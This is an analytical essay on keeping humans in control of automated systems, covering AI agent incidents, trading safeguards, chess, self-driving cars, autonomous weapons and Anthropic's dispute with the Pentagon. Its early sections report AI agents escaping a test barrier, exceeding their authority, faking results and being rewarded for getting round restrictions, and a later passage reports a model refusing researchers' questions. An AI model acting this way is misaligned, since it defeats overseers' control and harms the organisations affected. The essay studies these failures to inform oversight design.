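The answer depends on whether the rule covers only the AI's final output (the narrow rule in the table) or everything the AI does to produce it (the strict rule). Under the strict rule, people must supply whatever the AI needs to read.

| Case | Narrow rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Only if the agent couldn't test its code on the live database | Yes |
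| Hugging Face | No, the agents only had to hand in a short code | Yes, but OpenAI couldn't have run this test |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Probably not, for the same reason | Yes, at the same cost |
| Epoch AI's website | No, the task was to bring back answers | Yes |
| German wiki | No | Yes |
| Medicare portal | No, the product was research | Yes, if a person fetched the documents |
| Bromide | No | No |

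The strict rule would have stopped all the agents, but it bars an assistant from opening web pages, which leaves it able to do little research. Limiting AI to research therefore usually has to mean applying the narrow rule, which would have failed in nearly every case.

Approving each action is a difficult compromise because agents can take so many. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, or two to three a minute, day and night. A more practical compromise is to limit what the agent can reach. The payments company could give its assistant a folder of downloaded invoices and no network connection, and let it work on them without restrictions. OpenAI thought it had a barrier of this kind, but its agents got out through a shared service it had left open so that they could install software.

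### How common are such incidents?

Nobody knows how often AI agents have exceeded their authority, and the published numbers measure different things. California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had made 27 cases public. METR has documented 44 incidents across the major developers, counting those in which agents faked results or acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. Many of those may turn out to be trivial, and California's figure is not a count of successful attacks.

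Even an exact count of incidents wouldn't give a rate, because nobody publishes the number of runs in which nothing happened. OpenAI's 80 incidents would be one in 125 test runs if there were 10,000 runs, but one in 125,000 if there were ten million. The two long reports on the Hugging Face case don't give an exact total either. METR says only that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and the 700 attackers would be 3.5% of 20,000 agents but 1% of 70,000. Because the attackers were all reading the same message board, neither percentage is good evidence of how often an agent working alone would do the same.

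Developers also choose most of what outsiders learn about incidents. In its complaint, California accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI replies that it published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one and told the organisations affected. It also says California is singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. That may well be true, and a laboratory that looks hard for incidents and reports them will appear worse than one that doesn't look. METR admits it kept this in mind when drafting its own report, because it didn't want to discourage companies from bringing in outsiders.

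The people who set up the tests share the blame. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks and a shared password, and ran them without the safeguards it puts in its products. In early experiments with the same hacking test, it found that its production instructions and software made the models over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task. That evidence suggests that products in ordinary use are less dangerous than these incidents imply, though Replit's agent was one such product.

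Poor test design is only a partial explanation. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that some agents had earned rewards for getting round restrictions. One agent had to change the time shown on a social media post, found no button for it, and took control of the machine to do it. This kind of behaviour became more frequent during at least one training run behind the model. A faulty task can therefore have effects beyond a single run, because training may turn the agent's workaround into a habit. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment, meaning the models' own aims and conduct, as of security.

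Harm from advice is even harder to count. An agent that breaks into a server leaves records and may set off an alarm. The bromide case became known only because the man was hospitalized and told his doctors what he had been eating. A list of AI incidents will therefore include many more cases involving agents than cases involving advice, even if bad advice does just as much damage.

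## What happened to human control in trading, chess and driving

Machines took on a larger role in trading, chess and driving before AI agents existed. These fields have decades of history, and in chess and driving people count the games and miles in which nothing went wrong. Developers of AI agents rarely publish comparable counts.

### Trading before and after the flash crash

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6%. Many large investors were using *portfolio insurance*, in which a computer model calculated how many stock-index futures to sell as prices fell. The software was advisory, and people carried out every sale, largely by shouting orders in a trading pit. But the models gave similar advice, so their users all sold into the same falling market. People did little to slow the selling, since each sale looked sensible to the firm making it. Economists disagree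 about how much this selling added to the crash.

American exchanges introduced *circuit breakers* the next year, rules that stop trading for everyone when prices move too far. Over the following two decades, electronic exchanges began matching orders without human help, and investment firms let programs split up large orders and time each piece.

On 6 May 2010 a fund manager wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Daly, in *The Telltale Trade*, identifies the firm as Waddell & Reed. It could have given the job to a broker or managed the sale personally, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, but it used a program that followed one rule, regardless of price or time:

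contracts to sell = 9% of the contracts that everyone traded in the previous minute

The rule ties sales to trading volume, on the assumption that a busy market can absorb more of them. But volume also rises when traders are rushing to get out. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reconstructs the day from records of individual trades. Volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its earlier level, so the rule called for nearly eight times as many sales. The contract lost 5.1% in about 13 minutes. By then, the waiting offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

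Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and within 23 minutes the contract was almost back to where it had started. Individual shares took longer to recover. Between 2:40 and 3 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from the securities' earlier prices, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

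Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, made the crash worse but did not cause it. These traders took the last available contracts ahead of slower traders. The paper recommends more short automatic pauses. One recovery doesn't prove that the pause worked, since buyers might have returned anyway. But if it did, a program stopped the fall before a person could have found out what was happening.

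A commissioner at the US futures regulator called for "deep breath mechanisms" in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*. American regulators and exchanges later adopted three main controls.

| Control | What sets it off | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close | Trading normally stops for 15 minutes; at 20% it stops for the day |
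| Price bands for single shares | A price reaches the edge of a band around its recent average and stays there | Trading in that share stops for five minutes |
| Pre-trade limits | A broker's order looks mistaken or would exceed its credit or capital limit | The broker's own system blocks the order |

None of these measures puts a person back in charge of approving orders. They have lasted, probably because they bind every competitor equally and barely slow trading on a normal day. The market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020. Circuit breakers can also do harm if traders rush to sell before the halt. China introduced them in January 2016 and suspended them after they closed its share markets on two days in the first week.

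### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, adopted the rule on pre-trade limits in November 2010. It was in force on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital, a broker responsible for about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out how. (Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.)

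Knight's order router, the program that split up customers' orders and sent the pieces to exchanges, still contained a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to detect when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for the router that reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work.

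From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and a Power Peg error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and no one acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began working on 212 small customer orders and kept trading because it had no counter to stop it. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

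Senior staff watched the positions grow, but their monitoring screen showed no limits, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. Engineers looked for the fault while the router kept running. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off Power Peg on those as well.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop an order. If the $6.65 billion of unwanted positions built up evenly, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit would have started blocking orders within the first second.

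Requiring a person to approve every customer order wouldn't have helped. A reviewer could have checked all 212 orders, but they were all genuine, and the fault was in how the router carried them out.

Knight's loss also weakens the hope that companies will be careful if they pay for their own accidents, because a company can't weigh a risk against its profits if its managers don't know the risk exists. Knight bore most of the cost itself. The loss was far larger than the fine and pushed the company to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Yet in its compliance reviews, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router went wrong. Ten months earlier, it had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly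 used test data, and it had fixed only that fault.

### AI agents as traders

The Bank of England expects AI agents to start trading. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, said in June 2026 that investors mainly use AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reports her warning that agents could make a stressed market more volatile if many respond to the same event in the same way.

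Suppose 100 firms each have a 10% chance of selling heavily on a bad day. If they decide independently, the chance that 30 or more sell together is below one in a million. If they all follow the same model, there is a 10% chance that all 100 sell together. These odds are the same whether people or AI systems place the trades, so advisory AI could cause the same sell-off if people usually take its advice, as they did in 1987.

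Breeden said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns*. The Bank is instead running simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to find out which features of agents lead to herding, and is considering circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, has since raised the concern that trading agents could collude.

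The governor, Andrew Bailey, gave a broader warning in September. He said that unless people have effective ways to intervene, a model that improves itself is like "a closed loop in which the model progressively governs itself" (Ingham, 2026, *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*). He wants rigorous testing before and after deployment, and thinks formal regulation is the wrong place to start. The Bank limits its own AI to an advisory role. Bailey has said it speeds up work for the committee that sets interest rates but makes no decisions (KBC, *AI boom could trigger market shocks, Bank of England boss warns*).

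Most financial firms that use agents seem to be doing something similar so far. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cites a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. These results cover only the firms that replied, and they are weak evidence of how those firms will behave when a competitor's agents start trading faster.

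Circuit breakers might contain trading agents, since an exchange can stop any order placed on it. Other parts of finance have no central point where transactions can be stopped. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, has warned that agents acting for ordinary customers could speed up a bank run, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. Freezing withdrawals for five seconds would help a bank very little, and freezing them for a day would probably frighten the customers who hadn't yet tried to withdraw.

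### Human and computer teams in chess

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Kasparov responded by promoting *advanced chess*, in which each player can consult a computer. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), he recalls beating Veselin Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, then only drawing 3–3 a month later when both had computers, which cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

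For some years teams of people and computers were better than either. In a 2005 online tournament that allowed any combination, two American amateurs using three computers finished ahead of grandmasters with computers of their own. Kasparov credits their method of deciding which positions to examine and which program to believe. As late as 2014, the writer Kevin Kelly reported in *Wired*, teams won 53 games in another open tournament while computers playing alone won 42. (Counts of wins mean little, though, unless teams and computers played equally often and on similar machines.)

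Gwern and others think that people no longer add anything to a chess program's play. A 2014 match gives this view less support than it seems to. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura lost 3–1 to the chess program Stockfish, with help from another program in two of the games and an extra pawn in the others. The program helping him was older and weaker than Stockfish, so the match shows only that a grandmaster couldn't make up the difference between the two. A fair test would give the team and the lone computer the same program, hardware and amount of time.

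Correspondence chess comes closest to a fair test of whether human judgement still adds much to a computer's play. Players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use computers. The great majority of games in its recent championship finals have been draws. If human judgement still added much, the players with the best judgement should win more often. But finalists have to qualify, so players who simply copy the computer's moves may have been eliminated earlier. Draws between careful players also don't show how either would do against a computer alone.

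Draws also make a small human contribution very hard to detect. Suppose a team wins 5% of its games against a computer and draws the rest. It scores 52.5%, an advantage of about 17 points on the usual rating scale, where the best grandmasters are hundreds of points behind the best programs. A 20-game match would still have a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of producing only draws. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that people went from adding a lot to adding so little that ordinary results can't show it, which is weaker than the popular claim. Nobody has shown convincingly that people make a good program worse.

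People kept control of one part of chess, tournaments between human players. These tournaments forbid help from computers, and organisers search players and analyse their moves to enforce the ban. The ban has survived even though a phone now plays better than the world champion, because spectators and players want a contest between people. Customers of a payments company have no similar wish for a clerk to match invoices.

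### Cars that need a driver's attention

A chess team whose human partner adds nothing at most loses a game, but the person in a car that partly drives itself has to catch the machine's worst errors, often within a few seconds.

This arrangement is Level 2 on the industry's standard scale, a form of supervised autonomy. The car steers, brakes and accelerates, while the driver has to watch the road constantly and be ready to take over without warning. At Level 4 the car needs no driver, but only within a defined area and set of conditions, so a Level 4 taxi is close to full autonomy.

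Google first tried something like Level 2. Around 2013 it let employees take home cars that could drive themselves on motorways, told them to pay attention and filmed them. John Krafcik, then chief executive of Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, told reporters in 2017 that the videos showed people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones. Google abandoned the product and concentrated on cars that need no driver. Competition may have had little to do with the decision, since Google had learned that its own staff wouldn't supervise the cars.

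American safety investigators found the same problem on public roads. In March 2018 a Tesla using its Autopilot system steered into a concrete barrier in Mountain View, California, and killed its driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the system's limitations and the driver, who failed to respond, probably because he was playing a game on his phone. It also criticised Tesla's method of checking that drivers were paying attention. In the same month an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never correctly classified her. The operator Uber employed to watch the road was looking at her phone.

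The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed 956 crashes in which drivers had reportedly been using Tesla's Autopilot. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. The agency concluded in 2024 that drivers expected more from the system than it could do, and that this had led to misuse and avoidable crashes. Tesla had recalled about two million cars a few months earlier to add more warnings, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

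Those counts don't give a crash rate, because NHTSA didn't have reliable figures for how far people drive with Autopilot on. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and a sister organisation studied crash records and insurance claims for cars from other makers. They found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, although simpler features such as automatic emergency braking do.

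A more reliable driving system can be more dangerous if drivers pay less attention. Suppose a car makes a serious error every 10,000 miles and its driver catches 99% of them. It crashes once every million miles. An improved version makes a serious error only every 100,000 miles, but its driver has grown used to doing nothing and catches only 80%. The improved car crashes once every 500,000 miles, twice as often. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation applies to anyone who checks a machine's work.

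### Cars that need nobody's attention

Waymo's taxis have no one in the driver's seat. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, a peer-reviewed study of driving through January 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared them with human drivers of similar vehicles in the same cities. Waymo's taxis had 96% fewer intersection crashes with other vehicles in which someone reported an injury. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, is 87% to 99%. For intersection crashes serious enough to set off an airbag, the reduction was 91% (76% to 98%). Injury crashes overall and crashes with serious injuries were also clearly less common, and none of the eleven crash types studied was significantly more common.

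Kusano and colleagues work for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage. But the crash data come from reports that companies must legally file with NHTSA, so Waymo would have to break the law to hide a crash. The comparison with human drivers involves more judgement, because people don't report every minor crash and researchers have to estimate the missing ones. That estimate matters much less for crashes that set off an airbag, and the reduction in those crashes is about as large.

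The study can't settle whether the cars cause fewer deaths, because deaths are too rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no more deadly than human drivers. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the answer is

−ln(0.05) / (1.09 / 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

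which is nearly five times the distance in the Waymo study.

This is the strongest available evidence that partial automation can be worse than full autonomy, but it is indirect. Nobody has run the same car on the same streets with and without a supervising driver. Some of the difference certainly comes from the cars, since Waymo's taxis carry expensive sensors. The roads also differed, because Waymo's taxis drove mainly on city streets, while many of the Tesla crashes happened on faster roads.

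Three conditions made Waymo's result possible. The task is narrow, because the car only has to drive, and only in places Waymo has chosen and mapped. Testing took a long time, as Google began the project in 2009 and Waymo didn't open a driverless service to the general public until 2020. The outcomes are also easy to measure, because a crash leaves damage, police reports and insurance claims, and a computer counts the miles.

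The long testing also depended on supervised autonomy, and for years Waymo's cars had trained drivers at the wheel whose only job was to watch. So supervision can work as a temporary stage with paid, monitored staff, even if it works badly as a permanent arrangement for commuters. The crash in Tempe shows that it can fail with paid staff too.

People still have some role in driverless cars. When a Waymo car encounters a confusing situation, such as an improvised road closure, it can request advice from a remote worker, which its software may use or reject. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which a machine advises the person making the decision.

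### How far the comparison with general-purpose AI holds

In all three fields, people stopped approving individual actions once the machine was fast or accurate enough, and moved to work that didn't require them to keep up with it. Exchanges set price limits, correspondence players choose which lines to analyse, and Waymo decides which streets its cars may use. A manager who wants to keep some control over AI agents has good precedents for that kind of role, but few for approving each step.

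But those machines had a fixed set of actions. Knight's router could do enormous damage, but only by buying and selling shares. A car can steer, brake and accelerate. The agents in the UK AI Security Institute's tests created false identities and pressed strangers to accept harmful code. Nobody had listed these actions beforehand or set limits on them. An agent with a browser and a command line also doesn't have to route all its actions through a single point like an exchange.

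It is also hard to build a record like Waymo's for general-purpose AI. To show with 95% confidence that a system causes a disaster in fewer than one task in a million, a company needs about three million tasks without one. Large developers' agents may complete that many in a day. But those tasks have to resemble the ones that matter, people have to be able to tell when one has gone badly, and the system has to stay much the same. Waymo also updates its software, but the job remains driving, and engineers can test a new version on old journeys. A new language model may be able to do things that its predecessor couldn't attempt, and the old model's safety record provides no evidence about those.

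The payments company could therefore follow Waymo's example for a task such as matching invoices to orders. It could let the AI work under supervision for a year, count the errors and remove the clerk if the record is good enough. It couldn't test an agent this way before letting it renegotiate supplier contracts, because each case is different and the problems with a bad agreement may take years to appear.

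## Human control over weapons

An army that waits for a person to decide may lose soldiers, a more serious loss than the customers a payments company may lose by keeping its clerk. Rivalry is also stronger in war than in almost any business, and governments are more explicit about the rule that a person must decide. How much this rule protects anyone depends on which decisions the person makes, because software can take over different parts of an attack.

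| | Who picks the target | Who or what carries out the attack | Last point at which a person can reliably stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting software | An officer, from names or places the software suggests | People, with ordinary weapons | Shortly before the weapon hits |
| Weapon with autonomous final guidance | An operator, usually on a video screen | The weapon, which steers itself to that target | When the operator confirms the target |
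| Autonomous weapon | The weapon, by matching sensor data to a description | The weapon | When somebody switches it on |

The Turkish broadcaster A News explains that someone who switches on an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A drone whose pilot finds the target and steers all the way to it doesn't belong in the table, however advanced it looks.

Some autonomous weapons are decades old. The American Patriot system can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically while a crew supervises. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. The crews had only seconds to overrule the system. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system had operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust its software.

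### Twenty seconds per name

In April 2024, the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to choose people to attack in Gaza. Their account came from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. The officers said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

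As the officers described it, Lavender was advisory AI, since people ordered and carried out every strike. But one officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that it belonged to a man, because the armed groups had no women in those roles. That check would miss a man whom Lavender had marked by mistake because he shared a militant's name or had acquired a militant's old phone. According to the officers, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% were correct. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 were wrong.

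At 20 seconds each, twenty officers could get through 37,000 names in a little over ten hours. At ten minutes each, they would need about 39 eight-hour days. (The 37,000 are people the system marked, not people the army attacked, so this shows only how much time a brief check saves.)

The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said that the system in question was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law.

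The two accounts differ partly over what to call the software, since a database that combines sources could also produce a ranked list. They differ much more over what the analysts did. Testimony from six people who say they took part is better evidence than one anonymous source, but outsiders can't check it, and the army has an interest in denying it. Records of when each analyst opened and approved each file would help settle the matter, but the army hasn't published any.

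Even if the officers are right, people were responsible for much of the harm. The officers said commanders had allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant. People set that policy, and it would have applied even with a perfectly accurate list.

### Jamming and the last few hundred metres

The pilot of a small attack drone steers by watching video sent by radio from its camera. Jamming drowns out the radio link with noise. Even without jamming, the link often fails near the end of the flight, when the drone drops low and trees or buildings come between it and the pilot. So the pilot is most likely to lose control just before the drone hits its target.

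Autonomous final guidance works around this. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and a small computer on the drone tracks that shape and steers toward it without further instructions. In a March 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar wrote that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. A unit would then need one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten. Few commanders would give up that improvement to have a pilot steer the last few hundred metres by hand.

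The technology was still rare when Bondar wrote. Of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024, about 10,000 were AI-enhanced. In July 2025 the software company Auterion said that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 Pentagon-funded guidance kits by the end of that year. Ukraine's security service said that the drones it used against Russian airbases in June 2025 could use AI to continue on planned routes if they lost their signal. People had chosen the targets, which were parked aircraft, long before that attack.

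Both armies also use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable as thin as fishing line. Radio jamming can't affect the cable, so the pilot keeps control until impact. The cable adds weight, can snag and limits the drone's range, but its popularity shows that armies competing to beat jamming did not always choose autonomy.

The harder case is a drone that loses its link before the pilot has found a target. Suppose a unit sends out 100 drones, and 40 lose their link before the pilot can mark a target. If 75% of the other 60 hit their targets, the unit gets 45 hits and the 40 are wasted. If the unit lets those 40 choose targets for themselves and half of them hit a vehicle, it gets 20 more hits, an increase of 44%, but some of those vehicles will be ambulances or tractors. These figures are invented, but any unit that loses many drones to jamming faces the same temptation, and letting the drones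 choose their own targets may require only new software.

Reports from 2026 don't establish how often armies have taken that step. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) describes growing concern about semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), activists say that drones able to strike on their own have already been used in some conflicts, though not widely. A wrecked drone looks the same whether a pilot or its software picked the target, and A News points out that public information often doesn't reveal how involved a person was in a particular attack.

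### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, though many people believe it does. A commander might exercise that judgment by deciding where and for how long to switch a weapon on.

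The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The Ukrainian drone that follows a marked vehicle is therefore semi-autonomous, while one that looks for a vehicle after losing its link is autonomous.

Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use in the field. Developers have to test them under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or prompt for instructions. Operators must also be able to understand its controls and switch it on and off.

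Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review. Some supervised defences, such as systems that protect a base or ship from a sudden missile attack, are also exempt because a person can't approve each interception in time. The deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

The directive is more demanding than a promise to keep a human in the loop, because testing and limits on time and area can still work when nobody has time to think. But it is the department's own policy, so the officials it restrains can rewrite it. It also allows an exception for urgent need, which is when breaking the rule would bring the greatest advantage.

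### A supplier refuses

Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to hold a stricter limit than the Pentagon's. The Pentagon was using Anthropic's Claude models on classified networks, and in September 2025 it insisted on being able to use them for "all lawful uses". According to the company's account in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

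Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limits in February, arguing that leading AI systems are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (Fortune, 2026). In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence and said that Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable. By its own reasoning, the company would lift the restriction once the models were reliable enough.

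Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the military did not want to develop weapons that operate without human involvement (Fortune, 2026). If so, the two sides disagreed less about whether to develop such weapons than about who could rule them out. The case for the Pentagon is that elected governments, not companies, should decide which lawful weapons to use. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds the practical point that a military can't base its plans on a vital supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

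Anthropic refused. In response, on 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these measures and calls the government's record justifying them "slim".

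Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the government had relied on two laws.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Early ruling | 26 March: for Anthropic | 8 April: against Anthropic |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful, and retaliation for Anthropic's public statements | 25 September: designation lawful, by two judges to one |
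| Position in late November | Permanent injunction against the government | Designation stands; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In the second case, the appeals court accepted that Anthropic could be excluded even if it meant no harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government had evidence of Claude refusing to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that the judges found it reasonable to fear a refusal during an operation. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version of Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. A restriction built into a model is harder to ignore,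 but on the court's reasoning it also gives the customer grounds to exclude the supplier.

The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The California judge found that the government was punishing Anthropic for speaking out, while the appeals court's majority found that it was reacting to failed contract talks. On 18 November the government urged the full appeals court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that the court would probably rehear it, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

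So a supplier can keep a restriction that a very powerful customer opposes, but doing so can be expensive. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The Pentagon also had trouble doing without Claude and kept using it for months after calling it a risk. But Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September officials expected to move all their classified AI work to other suppliers by October, and Anthropic's restriction doesn't protect anyone from a weapon that runs on another company's model.

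Suppliers can block a use only if all of them refuse. If five companies could provide a suitable model and each had an 80% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all five refused would be only 33%. OpenAI, which still works for the department, says its contracts forbid using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That sounds close to Anthropic's limit, but the contract wording OpenAI published at the end of February applied only where law, regulation or department policy already required human control. If that wording is still in force, the limit depends on Directive 3000.09, which the department itself writes.

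### Two more years in Geneva

A treaty would bind the suppliers and armies of every country that joined it. Countries have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. They met in Geneva for a review conference from 16 to 21 November 2026.

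In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations. A group of 50 states wanted experts to meet for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording through the week. (He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.)

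| When | What the draft would have countries do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | Negotiate "an instrument", including prohibitions and restrictions |
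| By 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" until the end, and delegates heard that its team had no instructions from Moscow to accept it. The agreed text gives a group of government experts until 2028 to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. Russia and the United States can still veto such an agreement.

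The United States objects that international humanitarian law already covers these weapons, since it requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take precautions. Le Poidevin reported in September that Washington prefers something like guidelines, and that Russia, India and Turkey support this position. Israel also opposed a timetable for a binding agreement. In an earlier paper for the same talks, the United States argued that autonomy could spare civilians by making attacks more precise. A weapon that recognises tanks well might indeed do less damage than unguided shells.

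Supporters of a treaty reply that the existing rules depend on somebody being able to judge each attack. A commander can't weigh civilian harm against military advantage if she doesn't know what the weapon will hit. This argument is strong for a weapon that searches a town for a day and weak for one that guards an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes. Presumably for this reason, the International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban only unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest, a position reported by A News. Activists suspect that the military powers want to avoid restrictions, and both explanations could be true.

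Even a strong treaty might not cover a system like Lavender. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) follows the usual definition of autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets based on sensor data rather than human input. Lavender might fall outside this definition because an officer who approves a name in 20 seconds still provides human input.

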